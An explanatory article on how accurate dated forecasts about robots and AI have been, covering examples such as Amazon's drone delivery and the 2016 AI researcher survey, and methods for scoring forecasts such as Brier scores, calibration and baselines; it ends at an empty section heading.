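# Predicting what robots will do by a given date: how accurate forecasts have been and why they miss in both directions

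## What a dated robotics forecast says

A dated robotics forecast is a statement that robots will, or will not, do something specific by a given year. Researchers make these forecasts in surveys, and company founders, government ministries and roboticists with blogs make them unprompted. Many of the years they named have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison is difficult, mostly because many forecasters leave out much of the information needed to judge whether they were right.

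A fairly careful example comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events. Its question *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* is about robots in ordinary kitchens and has a deadline of January 1, 2030. In 2025, the median probability among 302 forecasters was 26%. The full terms are in the question of the same name on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

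The robot must cook at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and more preparation than heating in a microwave. Its failure rate can be at most 1%, and it can take no more than 130% of the time a professional cook would. It has to work in at least three kitchens that it did not encounter in training, and it gets up to a week to learn where things are. Together, these requirements form a milestone, which is a description of what a robot is to do that is precise enough for people to agree later whether it happened. The forecast consists of this milestone, the date and the 26%.

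Even here the criteria are somewhat loose, because Metaculus doesn't set a number of attempts and leaves the verdict to its administrators. The number matters because a robot that spoils one dish in twenty would still have about a 36% chance of making twenty in a row without a mistake (0.95 to the power of 20). Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 good dishes in a row.

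Most forecasts are much looser. In 2016, Stone, Brooks and colleagues wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that new research on robot arms would "eventually be applicable in the home, perhaps around 2025". This gives an approximate date and a vague task. It sets no standard for success, and "perhaps" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance. A lenient judge could accept one arm loading one dishwasher, while a strict one could require a robot that ordinary families buy.

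Forecasters can also fix the probability and estimate the year. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put a 50% probability on high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews such surveys, notes that framing the question differently can produce substantially different answers.

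### Horizon, overshoot and undershoot

On December 1, 2013, Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, showed American television viewers a small delivery drone. The interviewer pressed him on when deliveries to customers would begin. In the CBS News transcript, *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), he ruled out anything before 2015 because regulators would not have rules ready, then guessed: "could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so."

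A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and its date. Bezos's horizon was four to five years, and his date was 2017 or 2018. The drones came later than that. By August 2026 they were making thousands of deliveries a day from 11 US sites, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), an announcement on Amazon's own news site. Bezos's guess was an overshoot, meaning that he expected more by his date than happened.

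His date was years off, but the rest of his forecast holds up well. He described delivering parcels of up to five pounds in half an hour within a radius of ten miles. The 2026 service carries items of five pounds or less. Orders arrive in 30 minutes at best and more often in about 60, and each site covers about 175 square miles, a radius of about 7.5 miles.

An undershoot is the opposite miss, in which more happens by the date than was forecast. If someone in 2013 had predicted that no retailer would deliver by drone before 2030, Amazon's service would have made that an undershoot. Real cases tend to be harder to classify. Rodney Brooks, who worked on the 2016 report and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted in January 2018 that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. His mid-2026 review, *House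 Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still lists that prediction as open. Waymo already sells driverless rides in San Francisco, which makes the prediction look like an undershoot. However, Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) describes a Waymo ride that ended somewhere other than his house, although Waymo had promised in the app to take him there.

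His wording, "no earlier than", matters for any scorecard because such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. It still counts as correct if the event never happens.

### From a demonstration to a changed economy

The date when drone delivery "happened" depends on which milestone one means. In a demonstration, a robot does a task under conditions its makers chose, sometimes only once. A product is a machine or service that customers can pay for. Deployment means that robots do the task for users repeatedly, in places outside their makers' control. Deployment at scale means that they do it in numbers large enough to matter compared with the human alternative. The last milestone is an effect on the economy, which would show up in prices, wages and the jobs people hold.

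Brooks thinks that people make "outrageously wrong" predictions because they jump between four time scales.

Brooks writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer. His main example is the neural network, the kind of software behind today's AI. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943 and settled on the dominant form around 1960, but neural networks did not overtake older methods of labelling images until 2012. Large language models took another decade. Brooks recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that one of his own contributions from the 1980s took thirty years to start becoming practical. Once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements may arrive about every six months, so anyone who starts watching then will overestimate how fast progress usually is.

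The second scale, hype, is the fastest. Brooks gives no duration, but his example took about a year. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. By August 2026 almost every AI advertisement he saw on a bus was about agents. Hype reflects what people are discussing, and it can rise and fall without any machine improving.

The third, deployment at scale, runs from a well-engineered product to mass adoption. Brooks estimates that this takes twenty years or more for software, even though copies cost nothing. Every computer science graduate student knew Linux, a free operating system from 1991, within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo now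 has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a number he calls tiny compared with all the cars in the city.

The fourth and slowest stage is reshaping the economy. Based on electrification, air travel and container shipping, Brooks estimates that this takes more than fifty years of continuous large-scale deployment.

These are rules of thumb from cases that Brooks picked himself. He does not test them against technologies that spread quickly, and the smartphone would be hard to fit to them. The timescales also depend heavily on the chosen starting date. Counting Linux from Unix, its 1969 ancestor, changes twenty-one years to forty-three. When a reader asked whether generative AI might be compressing the cycles, Brooks answered that people in all his examples had believed their own time was different. That is a fair warning, but it is not evidence about the present case. The ordering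 still holds up, as does the point that the gaps between a demonstration, wide use and a changed economy can each last decades.

The four scales also leave out a product's first sale, which many forecasts are about. Brooks separated it from laboratory demonstrations in his 2018 predictions. He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any US home would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

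A product can also be an easier milestone than a demonstration if it is held to a lower standard. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a machine that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. In July 2026 its forecasters put the chance at 74%, nearly three times the figure for the cook. But the headline question sets no failure rate, so a cheap robot that learns to fold towels badly might pass. Sales forecasts measure something different, since a household robot could sell without being able to cook. For Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), which covers robots for domestic tasks, the estimate in October 2025 was 3.47 million before 2031.

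These durations are a good reason to look mainly at forecasts made 5 to 15 years ahead. A forecast for two or three years ahead is mostly a guess about the schedule of a machine that already exists in a laboratory. Over ten years, the machine usually has to get from one stage to the next, which is much harder to judge. Forecasts beyond fifteen years are hard to check. Brooks marked several of his 2018 predictions "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, so nobody can confirm them for another two decades. Terms can also change meaning. In 2018 Brooks used "flying cars" to mean vehicles that could both drive on a road and fly, but he now finds people using the term for electric helicopters without wheels. The limits of five and fifteen years are approximate, and Bezos's guess falls right at the lower one.

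### One sentence, four answers

Take the sentence "robots will deliver parcels by 2028".

The forecast is arguably already true if it is read as a claim about demonstrations. In July 2026 Boston Dynamics released a video of Spot, its four-legged robot, with a conveyor belt on its back. *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot* (Popa, 2026) describes how a driver loads the parcels, Spot walks up to the house, and the belt turns to set them down. Brooks would not count this, because his version of the milestone requires the robot to get from the vehicle into the house and put the package inside the front door. In mid-2026 he wrote that nobody had shown a plausible demonstration.

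At the product stage, the answer depends on whether drones count as robots. If they do, Amazon customers around Phoenix or Tampa can already pay to have one deliver their order. On the ground, Amazon is still running a trial rather than a service. It began testing four-legged robots with customers in Austin, Texas, only in December 2026, according to *Amazon tests stair-climbing delivery robots in Texas* (Nield, 2026). Safety staff accompany the robots, according to Pixel Magazine's *Amazon começa a testar robots que levam encomendas até à porta* (2026).

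At scale, the sentence is false today and will very likely stay false through 2028. Carriers in the United States handled 63.3 million parcels a day in 2025, according to Pitney Bowes' *Parcel Shipping Index* (2026). Amazon handled 6.9 billion that year, or about 19 million a day. If "thousands" of drone deliveries means as many as ten thousand a day, drones carry about one in 1,900 Amazon parcels. To carry even 1% of the country's parcels, robots would need to make more than 600,000 deliveries a day. An effect on the economy, such as a visible fall in the number of delivery drivers, is even further off.

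Reporters confuse one stage with another. The day after Bezos's interview, The Washington Times (2013) reported that drones would be doing "much of" Amazon's deliveries within five years. Bezos had guessed that a service might exist by then, and had said separately that 86% of Amazon's deliveries were light enough for a drone. His forecast was off by years, and after thirteen years drones are still nowhere near making much of Amazon's deliveries.

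### How people build and train robots

Part of the gap between a good video and a working service comes from how robots learn, which is a harder problem than the hardware. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, a set of slides by Brooks (2025), traces much of the hardware to other industries. Smartphones made cameras and motion sensors small and cheap, electric scooters did the same for strong motors and battery cells, and household appliances brought three-dollar processors. Robots also carry far more computing power than they once did.

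The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers can write it by hand as a set of rules, but in many newer robots it is a neural network that they train on examples. Some examples are human demonstrations (distinct from the demonstrations companies give to the public), in which a person steers the robot's arms through the task or films their own hands doing it. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles what the person did. The Mozilla Foundation, in an otherwise satirical piece, describes people earning up to $25 an hour to film themselves folding laundry with a smartphone strapped to their forehead.

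Simulation is the other main source of practice. A software copy of the robot attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This costs little and breaks nothing, but the accuracy of the simulated physics limits what the robot can learn. Cloth is a hard case because the robot has to learn how different fabrics respond. People already know this, which Knowable Magazine says is why they can easily fold an unfamiliar T-shirt.

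Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of data, and add robot examples to it. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) ties the speed of future progress to the supply of high-quality training data and to how well developers combine such models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Success in the kitchen where a robot trained is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another kitchen. The Metaculus condition about unfamiliar kitchens guards against relying on that evidence.

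### Forecasts, targets, promises and scenarios

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public arguments about AI rarely end in "precise, falsifiable forecasts". Their project collects such forecasts from 339 experts. Many dated statements about robots are not forecasts, and it would be unfair to score them as if they were.

A forecast is what somebody expects to happen, while a target is what an organisation is trying to achieve and may miss because it runs out of money or its managers change their minds. Amazon's plan to serve nearly 500 US cities and towns by drone by the end of 2026, a sixfold increase announced in August, is a target. One can record whether Amazon hit it, but it is a prediction only if the company also says that it expects to succeed. Companies constantly blur this distinction. Greenawalt writes in the same announcement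 that the service "plans to" reach those places and that it "will". Where a company says "will" and gives a date, it seems fair to score the statement as a prediction, as long as one remembers that the company had something to sell.

Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, describes what Bezos said in the 2013 interview as a promise. Someone who makes a promise takes on an obligation and has good reason to sound surer than the evidence allows. Bezos did make a promise when he said "It will work, and it will happen", but he gave no date for it, so it can never be overdue. He also made a hedged guess of four or five years, which can be scored.

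A scenario describes one way events might go. A different outcome doesn't make it wrong, and nobody can score it until someone attaches a probability. Even then, the number can be misinterpreted. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked the experts what share of the panel would pick each description as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics pointed out that the experts had been predicting the result of a future vote.

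## How to score a forecast after its date

To score a forecast, a judge first decides whether the milestone happened, which is called resolving the forecast, and then compares the answer with the probability the forecaster gave. The comparison is arithmetic, but people who have read the same evidence can disagree about whether the milestone happened.

### Deciding whether it happened

There are four things to check before marking a milestone as reached.

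1. Did the machine meet the stated standard? A robot that folds laundry as well as a tired parent may be far from folding it as well as a shop assistant.
2. Did it do so under the stated conditions? These include the place, the number of attempts, the time allowed and the amount of training.
3. Did it have hidden help? With robots this is often remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise a machine or take it over when it gets stuck.
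4. Is the forecast about what someone has done, or about what someone could do? Survey questions often ask when a task will be "feasible", and a laboratory may be able to do something that it never bothers to do.

Forecasters often leave out a condition that later turns out to matter. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) reviewed predictions he had made a year earlier, several of them about programs that learn to play Atari games. He had given an 80% chance that the best median score at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional game tester. A program named Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than the programs of 2016. The best score Brundage knew of from a program with resources comparable to theirs was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist he consulted,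 thought the forecast was false if programs were compared at equal computing power. Brundage had set no limit on computing power, so he marked the forecast true and told readers about the problem. That seems right, since a judge who adds conditions afterwards can make almost any forecast fail.

Hidden help can be hard to spot even in a video game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists several kinds. Some researchers ended each training round when the program lost its first life, which helped it learn to avoid dying. Some removed the buttons that do nothing in a particular game. Many used a version of the console that responded identically every time, so a program could memorise a winning sequence of moves. When Toromanoff and his co-authors retrained Rainbow, a leading program, without these aids, its median score fell from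 4.2% to 2.6% of the human world record.

With robots, the equivalent might be an operator standing off camera, or a video that shows only the tenth attempt. Safety staff walk beside Amazon's stair-climbing delivery robots in Austin. The trial can still count as a demonstration, but anyone judging a forecast about unaccompanied robots would need to know how often the staff step in.

### The Atari dispute

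One survey question about Atari games shows how all of this can go wrong at once. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would manage 32 tasks, including this one: "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." The organisers asked when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to.

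Researchers were asked the question in two ways. When asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, the median researcher gave 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%. A different group, asked for the probability within a given number of years, gave 50% within 10 years and only 60% within 20. Both groups were small, with 19 and 20 people.

In March 2020 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced a program that beat the usual human score on all 57 games of the standard Atari test. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Katja Grace, who had helped run the survey, then considered four doubts about whether this settled the question in *Atari early* (2020).

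The first doubt was whether the program had outperformed professional game testers. For at least 49 of the games, the human scores came from a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours and then played rounds of up to five minutes with the sound off. Grace suspected the tester was not a top player, because she easily found higher scores online. The tester's level also varied a lot between games. In *Skiing*, the human score was 92% of the way from random play to the best possible result. Across 58 games, though, Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median world record was 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score. Still, the survey question was about testers, and the program did beat them.

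Grace then asked whether the program used game-specific knowledge. DeepMind applied the same method and settings to every game, which she thought would satisfy most readings of the phrase. The program needed 78 billion frames of practice to beat the human score in *Skiing*, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. But the question set no limit on practice, whereas a neighbouring question in the survey allowed only 20 minutes.

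The third doubt was about the word "all". Atari's console had hundreds of games, and Agent57 played 57. Grace pointed out that researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 suitable games, so they should be fairly representative. If the program would have failed at six of the 123, there is only about a 4% chance that the sample would have included none of those six. But AI researchers had then spent eight years improving their programs on the chosen games, which weakens the argument. Grace thought that a well-resourced laboratory could probably close any remaining gap within a year.

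Finally, Grace asked whether anything else was wrong with the result. She knew of nothing, but suggested waiting a few weeks. One possible objection is that Badia and colleagues reported the highest average score the program reached at any point in training, which tends to overstate a program's performance. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible. The survey's median had given only a 10% chance of that by 2021, so on her reading the survey underestimated progress.

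Three years later, Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the survey and marked the same task as not reached. He counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved. The definition of "feasible" allowed for a year of work, so he compared achievements up to February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with what the researchers had expected to be feasible after five and a half. This comparison assumes that somebody tried the task.

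Levermore's rule can't explain his verdict by itself, because Agent57 had been public for almost three years by then. The rule can explain it if "all Atari games" means every Atari game. DeepMind had shown results for only 57, and a judge who counts only public achievements can't extend those results to the other games, as Grace did.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also marked the task as not reached, but he had changed it in his table to beating "the best human Atari players", a much higher standard than beating professional testers. His verdict is easy to defend on that standard. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that even programs that beat the human baseline on all 57 games were far from superhuman when compared with world records.

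Grace's reading is the closest to what the researchers were asked. Levermore accepts that a task can be feasible even if no one has done it, and calls his count conservative. The big advantage of his rule is that other people can check it, whereas judging whether a laboratory could do something within a year is itself a forecast.

### Two scores for a probability

Once a judge has decided whether the milestone happened, the simplest way to score a probability is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces this score to a 1950 paper by Brier, and the main alternative, the logarithmic score, to a 1952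 paper by Good.

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Again, 0 is perfect and lower is better. Some authors flip the scale. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), for example, defines the Brier score as one minus the squared gap, so higher is better.

Suppose a roboticist gives a milestone a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 15, and a judge checks in year 7 whether it has happened. The roboticist gave no probability for year 7, and the simplest way to estimate one is to draw a straight line between the forecasts for years 5 and 10. Year 7 is two fifths of the way between them, so the probability is 10% plus two fifths of 40 percentage points, or 26%.

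If the milestone has not happened by then, the Brier score is 0.26 squared, or 0.068, and the log loss is −ln(0.74), or 0.30. If it has happened, the Brier score is 0.74 squared, or 0.55, and the log loss is −ln(0.26), or 1.35. The roboticist does worse in the second case because they thought the milestone was unlikely, though they weren't confident that it wouldn't happen.

Judges can make assumptions other than a straight line. Levermore rounded down to the last probability the researchers had stated, which would give 10% here and a Brier score of either 0.01 or 0.81. He thought this penalised the researchers unfairly, but using straight lines changes the survey's overall score only slightly, from the 0.21 he reported to about 0.22.

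Both scores have a useful property: forecasters get the best average result by stating what they really believe. Say that someone believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. By their own lights, they should expect a Brier score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the same whatever probability they state. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so stating a probability higher or lower than the one they believe makes their expected score worse. The logarithmic score works the same way. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper.

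Some scores that look reasonable lack this property. The table shows the score that a forecaster who believes the probability is 26% should expect from stating various probabilities. The score in the last column is the unsquared gap between the stated probability and the outcome.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.260 | infinite | 0.260 |
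| 10% | 0.218 | 0.677 | 0.308 |
| 26% | 0.192 | 0.573 | 0.385 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

This forecaster does best under the plain gap by claiming that the milestone certainly won't happen. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that people still commonly use a score of this kind. Marking each forecast right or wrong does not reward lying, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it cannot distinguish between probabilities on the same side of 50%. For example, forecasts of 49% and 1% would get the same mark.

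The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the Brier score for that forecast is 1, which good forecasts elsewhere can offset, but the log loss is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that the Brier score can even favour overconfidence about rare events. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%. Likewise, if a robot has a 3% chance of arriving by a given date, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than one of 7%. Anyone who wants to penalise forecasters for wrongly ruling things out should therefore report log loss as well, perhaps treating 0% as 1% so that a single forecast doesn't determine the whole average.

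When there are few forecasts, one verdict can change the result noticeably. The first version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.19. Readers then persuaded him to change two of his 32 verdicts, which raised the score to 0.21. One change had no effect because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The other changed the verdict on an event forecast at 10% from "didn't happen" to "happened", which raised that forecast's score from 0.01 to 0.81. Accepting Grace's reading of the Atari question would have a similar effect and raise the overall score to 0.24.

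### Calibration and simple baselines

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To check this, a judge groups forecasts with similar probabilities and counts how many came true in each group.

Checking calibration takes a lot of forecasts. Levermore had only seven at 50% and one at 90%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave seven independent events a 50% chance would expect three or four to happen. But 45% of the time, either fewer than three or more than four would happen. So a chart based on these seven forecasts could make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look badly wrong.

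Good calibration is also not enough. If three of ten milestones happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but didn't identify which milestones were more likely. A forecaster who gave 60% to five milestones, including the three that happened, and 0% to the other five is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.12.

The first forecaster is a good baseline, a simple rule that a real expert ought to beat. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a paper about weather forecasts, uses the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. Here the skill score is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or 0.43. Zero would mean the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative score would mean it did worse.

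How good a Brier score looks depends on the baseline. Saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33. The surveyed researchers' 0.21 is better than both. However, Levermore found that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, and giving every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. The researchers did about as well as someone who knew how many tasks would succeed but not which ones, though nobody in 2016 could have known how many would.

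Levermore tried another kind of baseline by randomly shuffling the forecast dates among tasks. The score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come sooner. He reported only one shuffle, though, and repeating it a few thousand times would give a much better test.

For a milestone with no useful history of similar cases, one possible baseline is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in each of the last *n* years, the rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening next year. For a task that robots have failed to do for 20 years, this means about 5% next year and 32% over the next ten. The rule uses no knowledge of robots or engineering, so it's a fair test of forecasters who claim to have that knowledge. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo made a comparison of this kind on 1,373 Metaculus questions.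 The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The smaller margin could mean that AI is harder to predict, or that people asked harder questions about it.

Easy questions can make a forecaster's average score look better. Brundage called two of the forecasts he scored "freebies", including a 95% chance that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017. He reported a Brier score of 0.22 for the full set. The other nine forecasts average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. A roboticist could improve an average in the same way by predicting every January that robots won't replace all plumbers that year.

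### How late, and how to count what has not happened

Brier scores measure how good a set of probabilities was, but not whether forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early or too late. To measure that, a judge can divide the actual waiting time by the predicted one. If a robot is predicted to arrive in five years and takes ten, the ratio is 2. The ratio is above 1 when the predicted date was too early and below 1 when it was too late. It also helps compare forecasts with different horizons, since being three years late matters much more for a two-year forecast than for a fifteen-year one.

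When a forecast gives several probabilities, the natural date to use is the one with a 50% chance. For the Atari question, that date was ten years away. On Grace's reading, the milestone happened in under four years, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 0.4. On Levermore's reading, it still hadn't happened after six and a half years, so the ratio was at least 0.65.

If nobody has reached a milestone yet, the time that has passed so far gives only a lower bound on the ratio, because the full waiting time is still unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive.

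Leaving out milestones until they happen can remove the worst forecasts from the score. Suppose an engineer predicted five robots, each within five years, and ten years have passed. One robot arrived after four years, another after six, and the other three haven't arrived. If only the first two are counted, the ratios of actual to predicted time are 0.8 and 1.2, and their average is exactly 1, so the engineer appears to have perfect judgement. But the other three ratios are all at least 2, so the median of all five is at least 2 and the average is at least 1.6.

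A better approach is to keep all five predictions and calculate what share had come true by a given multiple of the predicted time. One of the five had come true by the predicted date, and two had by twice the predicted time. If the engineer meant that each prediction had an even chance of coming true by its date, about half should have done so.

Scoring forecasts before their dates have passed causes a different bias. Alexander found that six tasks in the 2016 survey had come earlier than the median date and six later, and took this as a sign that the researchers had no bias in either direction. But all six of the early tasks had a median date of 2026, so when he wrote in 2023, they could be early or undecided but not late. A fair comparison would include only tasks whose dates had passed, or would wait until 2026 to count the rest.

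### Missing probabilities, vague words and moved dates

Many of the forecasts that people most want to score don't state a probability, so the score depends on the judge's guess about what the wording means. If a strict judge decides that the 2016 forecast of robot arms in homes "perhaps around 2025" failed, its Brier score is an excellent 0.04 when the judge reads "perhaps" as 20%, and a terrible 0.64 when they read it as 80%.

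It's better not to calculate a Brier score for a forecast that doesn't give a numerical probability. A judge can still record whether the event happened by the date and calculate the ratio between the predicted and actual waiting times. If a probability is unavoidable, the judge should calculate the score for both the lowest and highest probabilities the wording could plausibly mean, and choose those probabilities before looking at the outcomes. Forecasts that something will happen no earlier than a given date need separate treatment because they set only an earliest date.

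Vague milestones are harder to score. Brundage predicted something "really impressive" in transfer learning, the use of what a program learned from one task to help with another. Wisely, he listed in advance what would count, such as a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, or agreement from seven out of ten experts chosen by someone else. A year later he asked a specialist, Sebastian Ruder. Ruder thought that there had been significant progress but that experts would struggle to agree on any particular achievement, and Brundage marked the forecast false.

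Brundage was equally strict about a forecast on the computer game *StarCraft*. He had predicted that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would bring progress, and that one of the three best programs in an annual competition would use it. The best program that used it came fourth. Brundage admitted that the forecast was a success under a plausible reading, but he scored it by the specific test. Most people scoring themselves are probably less strict. A good safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the result decide, ideally without knowing who made the forecast or what probability they gave. If strict and lenient readings give different answers, the judge can publish both scores.

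Revising a forecast date is often sensible, but each version should stay in the record as a separate forecast with its own horizon. Suppose a company says in 2015 that its robot will be on sale by 2018. In 2017 it changes the date to 2020, and in 2020 it changes it to 2022. The robot goes on sale in 2023. The three forecasts have ratios of actual to predicted time of 2.7, 2 and 1.5. Someone who looked only at the last one would think the company was just a year late.

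It is also useful to check how far a predicted date moves when the forecast is repeated. A forecaster who always says "ten years from now" isn't learning anything from the passing years, unlike one who makes a real prediction by sticking to 2030. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 with the same wording, and Alexander calculated that the median task's predicted date had moved three years later in the six years between surveys, halfway between the two extremes. Most of the 2022 respondents were new, so the shift shows a habit of the field more than of individual researchers. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, without really thinking about the date it implied.

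### Lists of failures and repeated tests

Articles about bad predictions usually collect the most embarrassing ones. Such a list can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out the total number of forecasts. Fifty failed predictions about robots would mean a failure rate of 83% if people had made 60 forecasts, but the rate could be as low as 1% if they had made 5,000.

Well-known failures are also a biased sample. People tend to remember bold forecasts by famous people, and bold forecasts are more likely to fail. Nobody writes an article about a manager who correctly predicted in 2015 that a warehouse would have more robots by 2020. Looking only at successes has the same flaw. For Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo graded his 2021 essay about the following five years. Grading a whole essay is useful, but an editor is more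 likely to ask this of someone whose later work became influential, as Kokotajlo's did, than of the many people whose 2021 essays were forgotten.

To measure an accuracy rate, a judge has to choose the set of forecasts without looking at how they turned out. The set could be every question in a survey, every dated statement in a company's annual reports or every prediction on someone's blog. A list of failed forecasts is useful for studying how forecasts go wrong, but it can't be used to work out how often they do.

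Even a complete set of forecasts may contain less evidence than it appears to, because one result can settle several of them. Brundage gave an 80% chance to an Atari score between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance to one between 400% and 500%. Ape-X scored 434%, so he got two successes from one result. He avoided this kind of double counting in transfer learning, where he had predicted both an impressive result and the techniques behind it. When there was no such result, he counted only one failure.

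The same thing happens on a larger scale with AI milestones. Alexander reports that, according to the judges, ChatGPT reached five of the survey's milestones at once. A researcher who had expected all five to take much longer is scored as wrong five times, but arguably made only one mistake by underestimating language models.

If *n* forecasts all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 32 forecasts carry about as much information as three independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation between robotics milestones, but it is unlikely to be zero. Folding shirts, loading dishwashers and building LEGO sets all depend on robot hands that can feel what they are holding. If such hands arrive late, a forecaster could miss all three dates.

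## What AI researchers predicted in surveys, and what happened

The survey that included the Atari question also included three robot tasks. In May and June 2016, the organisers contacted 1,634 people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, so the survey was ten years old by mid-2026. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people replied, about one in five.

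To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each person four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random. Only 28 people forecast the robot race, 30 forecast laundry folding and 35 forecast LEGO assembly. Some named years and the rest gave probabilities, so the median year for each of these tasks probably comes from about 15 people. The respondents were machine learning researchers, who had no particular reason to know hardware details such as how fast a motor can swing a robot's leg.

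### Three tasks for robots

As with Atari, the researchers estimated when a top laboratory could do each task with less than a year's work. In the full wording given by AI Impacts, the laundry task was to "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." The race task was to "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" while "using a bipedal robot body". The last task was to "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with "non-specialized robotics hardware".

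The standards differ a lot. A laundry robot has to match the quality and speed of a typical shop worker, while a running robot has to beat the world's best runners. The LEGO task doesn't compare the robot with people, but it requires the robot to be able to assemble any set.

The table shows the median answers for these tasks and for two mathematical ones. The last column comes from the people who gave probabilities.

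| Task | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% |
| Win a 5 km race | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5 | 10 | 15 | 57.5% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | 5% |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% |

When Grace and her co-authors combined the two kinds of answer, they got a 50% chance of success within 5.6 years for laundry, 8.4 for LEGO and 11.8 for the race. People who named years also put laundry first, but people who gave probabilities put LEGO slightly ahead. Both groups thought a robot would fold laundry decades before a computer won the Putnam.

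### The score in 2023

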